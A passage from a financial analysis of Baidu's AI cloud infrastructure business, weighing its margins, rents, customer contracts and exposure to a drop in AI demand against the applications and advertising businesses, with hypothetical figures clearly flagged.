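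The gap between applications and infrastructure could be much smaller in profit than in revenue. Baidu publishes neither business's gross margin, but suppose, using made-up figures, that applications have a margin of 70% and infrastructure 20%. Applications would then earn RMB1.82 billion in gross profit a quarter and infrastructure RMB1.64 billion, so Li's prediction would already have come true. If applications do earn that much, Baidu could answer the critics most easily by publishing the figure.

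Baidu also defended the infrastructure business itself. On the November call, it said the business's profit and profit margin had both risen from the previous quarter and from a year earlier, and that it supplied a much larger share of total profit. The comparison with 2025 is hard to trust because the write-down may have removed some of the business's depreciation. The comparison with the previous quarter doesn't have that problem, so it is better evidence. But a margin that rises from, say, 15% to 20% can still be far below what advertising earned, so Baidu's overall margin can keep falling while both of its businesses improve.

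Li also told analysts that infrastructure investments were paying for themselves sooner. A modest increase in rents can turn a bad investment into a good one. The server in the earlier depreciation example never quite paid for itself, but it would have done so in about three years and seven months if its rent had been 20% higher in every year.

Rents had been rising in 2026 because computing was scarce. Goldman Sachs also credited better use of Baidu's existing machines, according to Caixin. Baidu has some control over how fully it uses its machines, but not over high rents. If the shortage ends in 2028, the servers it bought in 2026 will earn less in their later years and take longer to pay for themselves than it now appears.

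Long contracts would protect Baidu from some of that. Its three largest GPU cloud customers by contract value all renewed for several years in 2026, and one of the new contracts is six times as long as the old one. More customers are also paying in advance. Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, said some companies had moved AI from trials into their main work and now need computing regularly.

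This is the most convincing of the replies because customers have committed their own money, but it is not a guarantee. The reports don't give the original contract length, so contracts six times as long could run for one year if they started at two months, or three years if they started at six. A contract also protects Baidu only while the customer can pay, and a customer that bought ahead because computing was scarce may want to renegotiate once it is cheap.

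### If Li's warning came true

Suppose that companies using AI see no gain and begin to cancel, and that Baidu loses 25% of its infrastructure revenue, about RMB2.1 billion a quarter. If it saved 20% of that amount in electricity and other costs, while costs such as depreciation and leases continued, its quarterly profit would fall by about RMB1.6 billion. That is nearly all of what the general business earned before share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026.

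A year earlier, losing a quarter of the line's revenue would have cost Baidu half as much. Its success in selling computing has therefore left it more exposed to the danger Li described.

How soon the trouble would arrive depends on who the customers are. Companies that rent machines to run agents for their own staff would be the first to cut back if the agents weren't worth the money. Developers that rent machines to train models could continue for as long as investors kept funding them. Baidu doesn't disclose either group's share of GPU cloud revenue. Caixin's article, which uses Baidu's data, says that over the past year Baidu met quite a few companies that had bought tokens eagerly and were now tightening their budgets. He Haijian was more reassuring in August, telling analysts that clear demand from customers and from Baidu's own businesses was driving its investment, and that most of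 the new equipment went into use quickly.

If outside customers give up machines, Baidu could use some of them for AI search, digital humans and training ERNIE, which could save it from buying more. But its own applications would have to earn enough to justify the machines' cost, and in 2026 their revenue wasn't growing.

Baidu would probably survive such a slump easily. It has about RMB226 billion in cash and investments after subtracting bank loans. If it kept using up RMB8.3 billion a quarter, as it did in the second quarter, that would last almost seven years, and Baidu could make it last longer by buying fewer servers. Its advertising business still brings in more revenue than infrastructure does, at a better margin. But if advertising revenue fell by another 22%, to about RMB9.3 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2027, infrastructure would need to grow only 14% to pass it.
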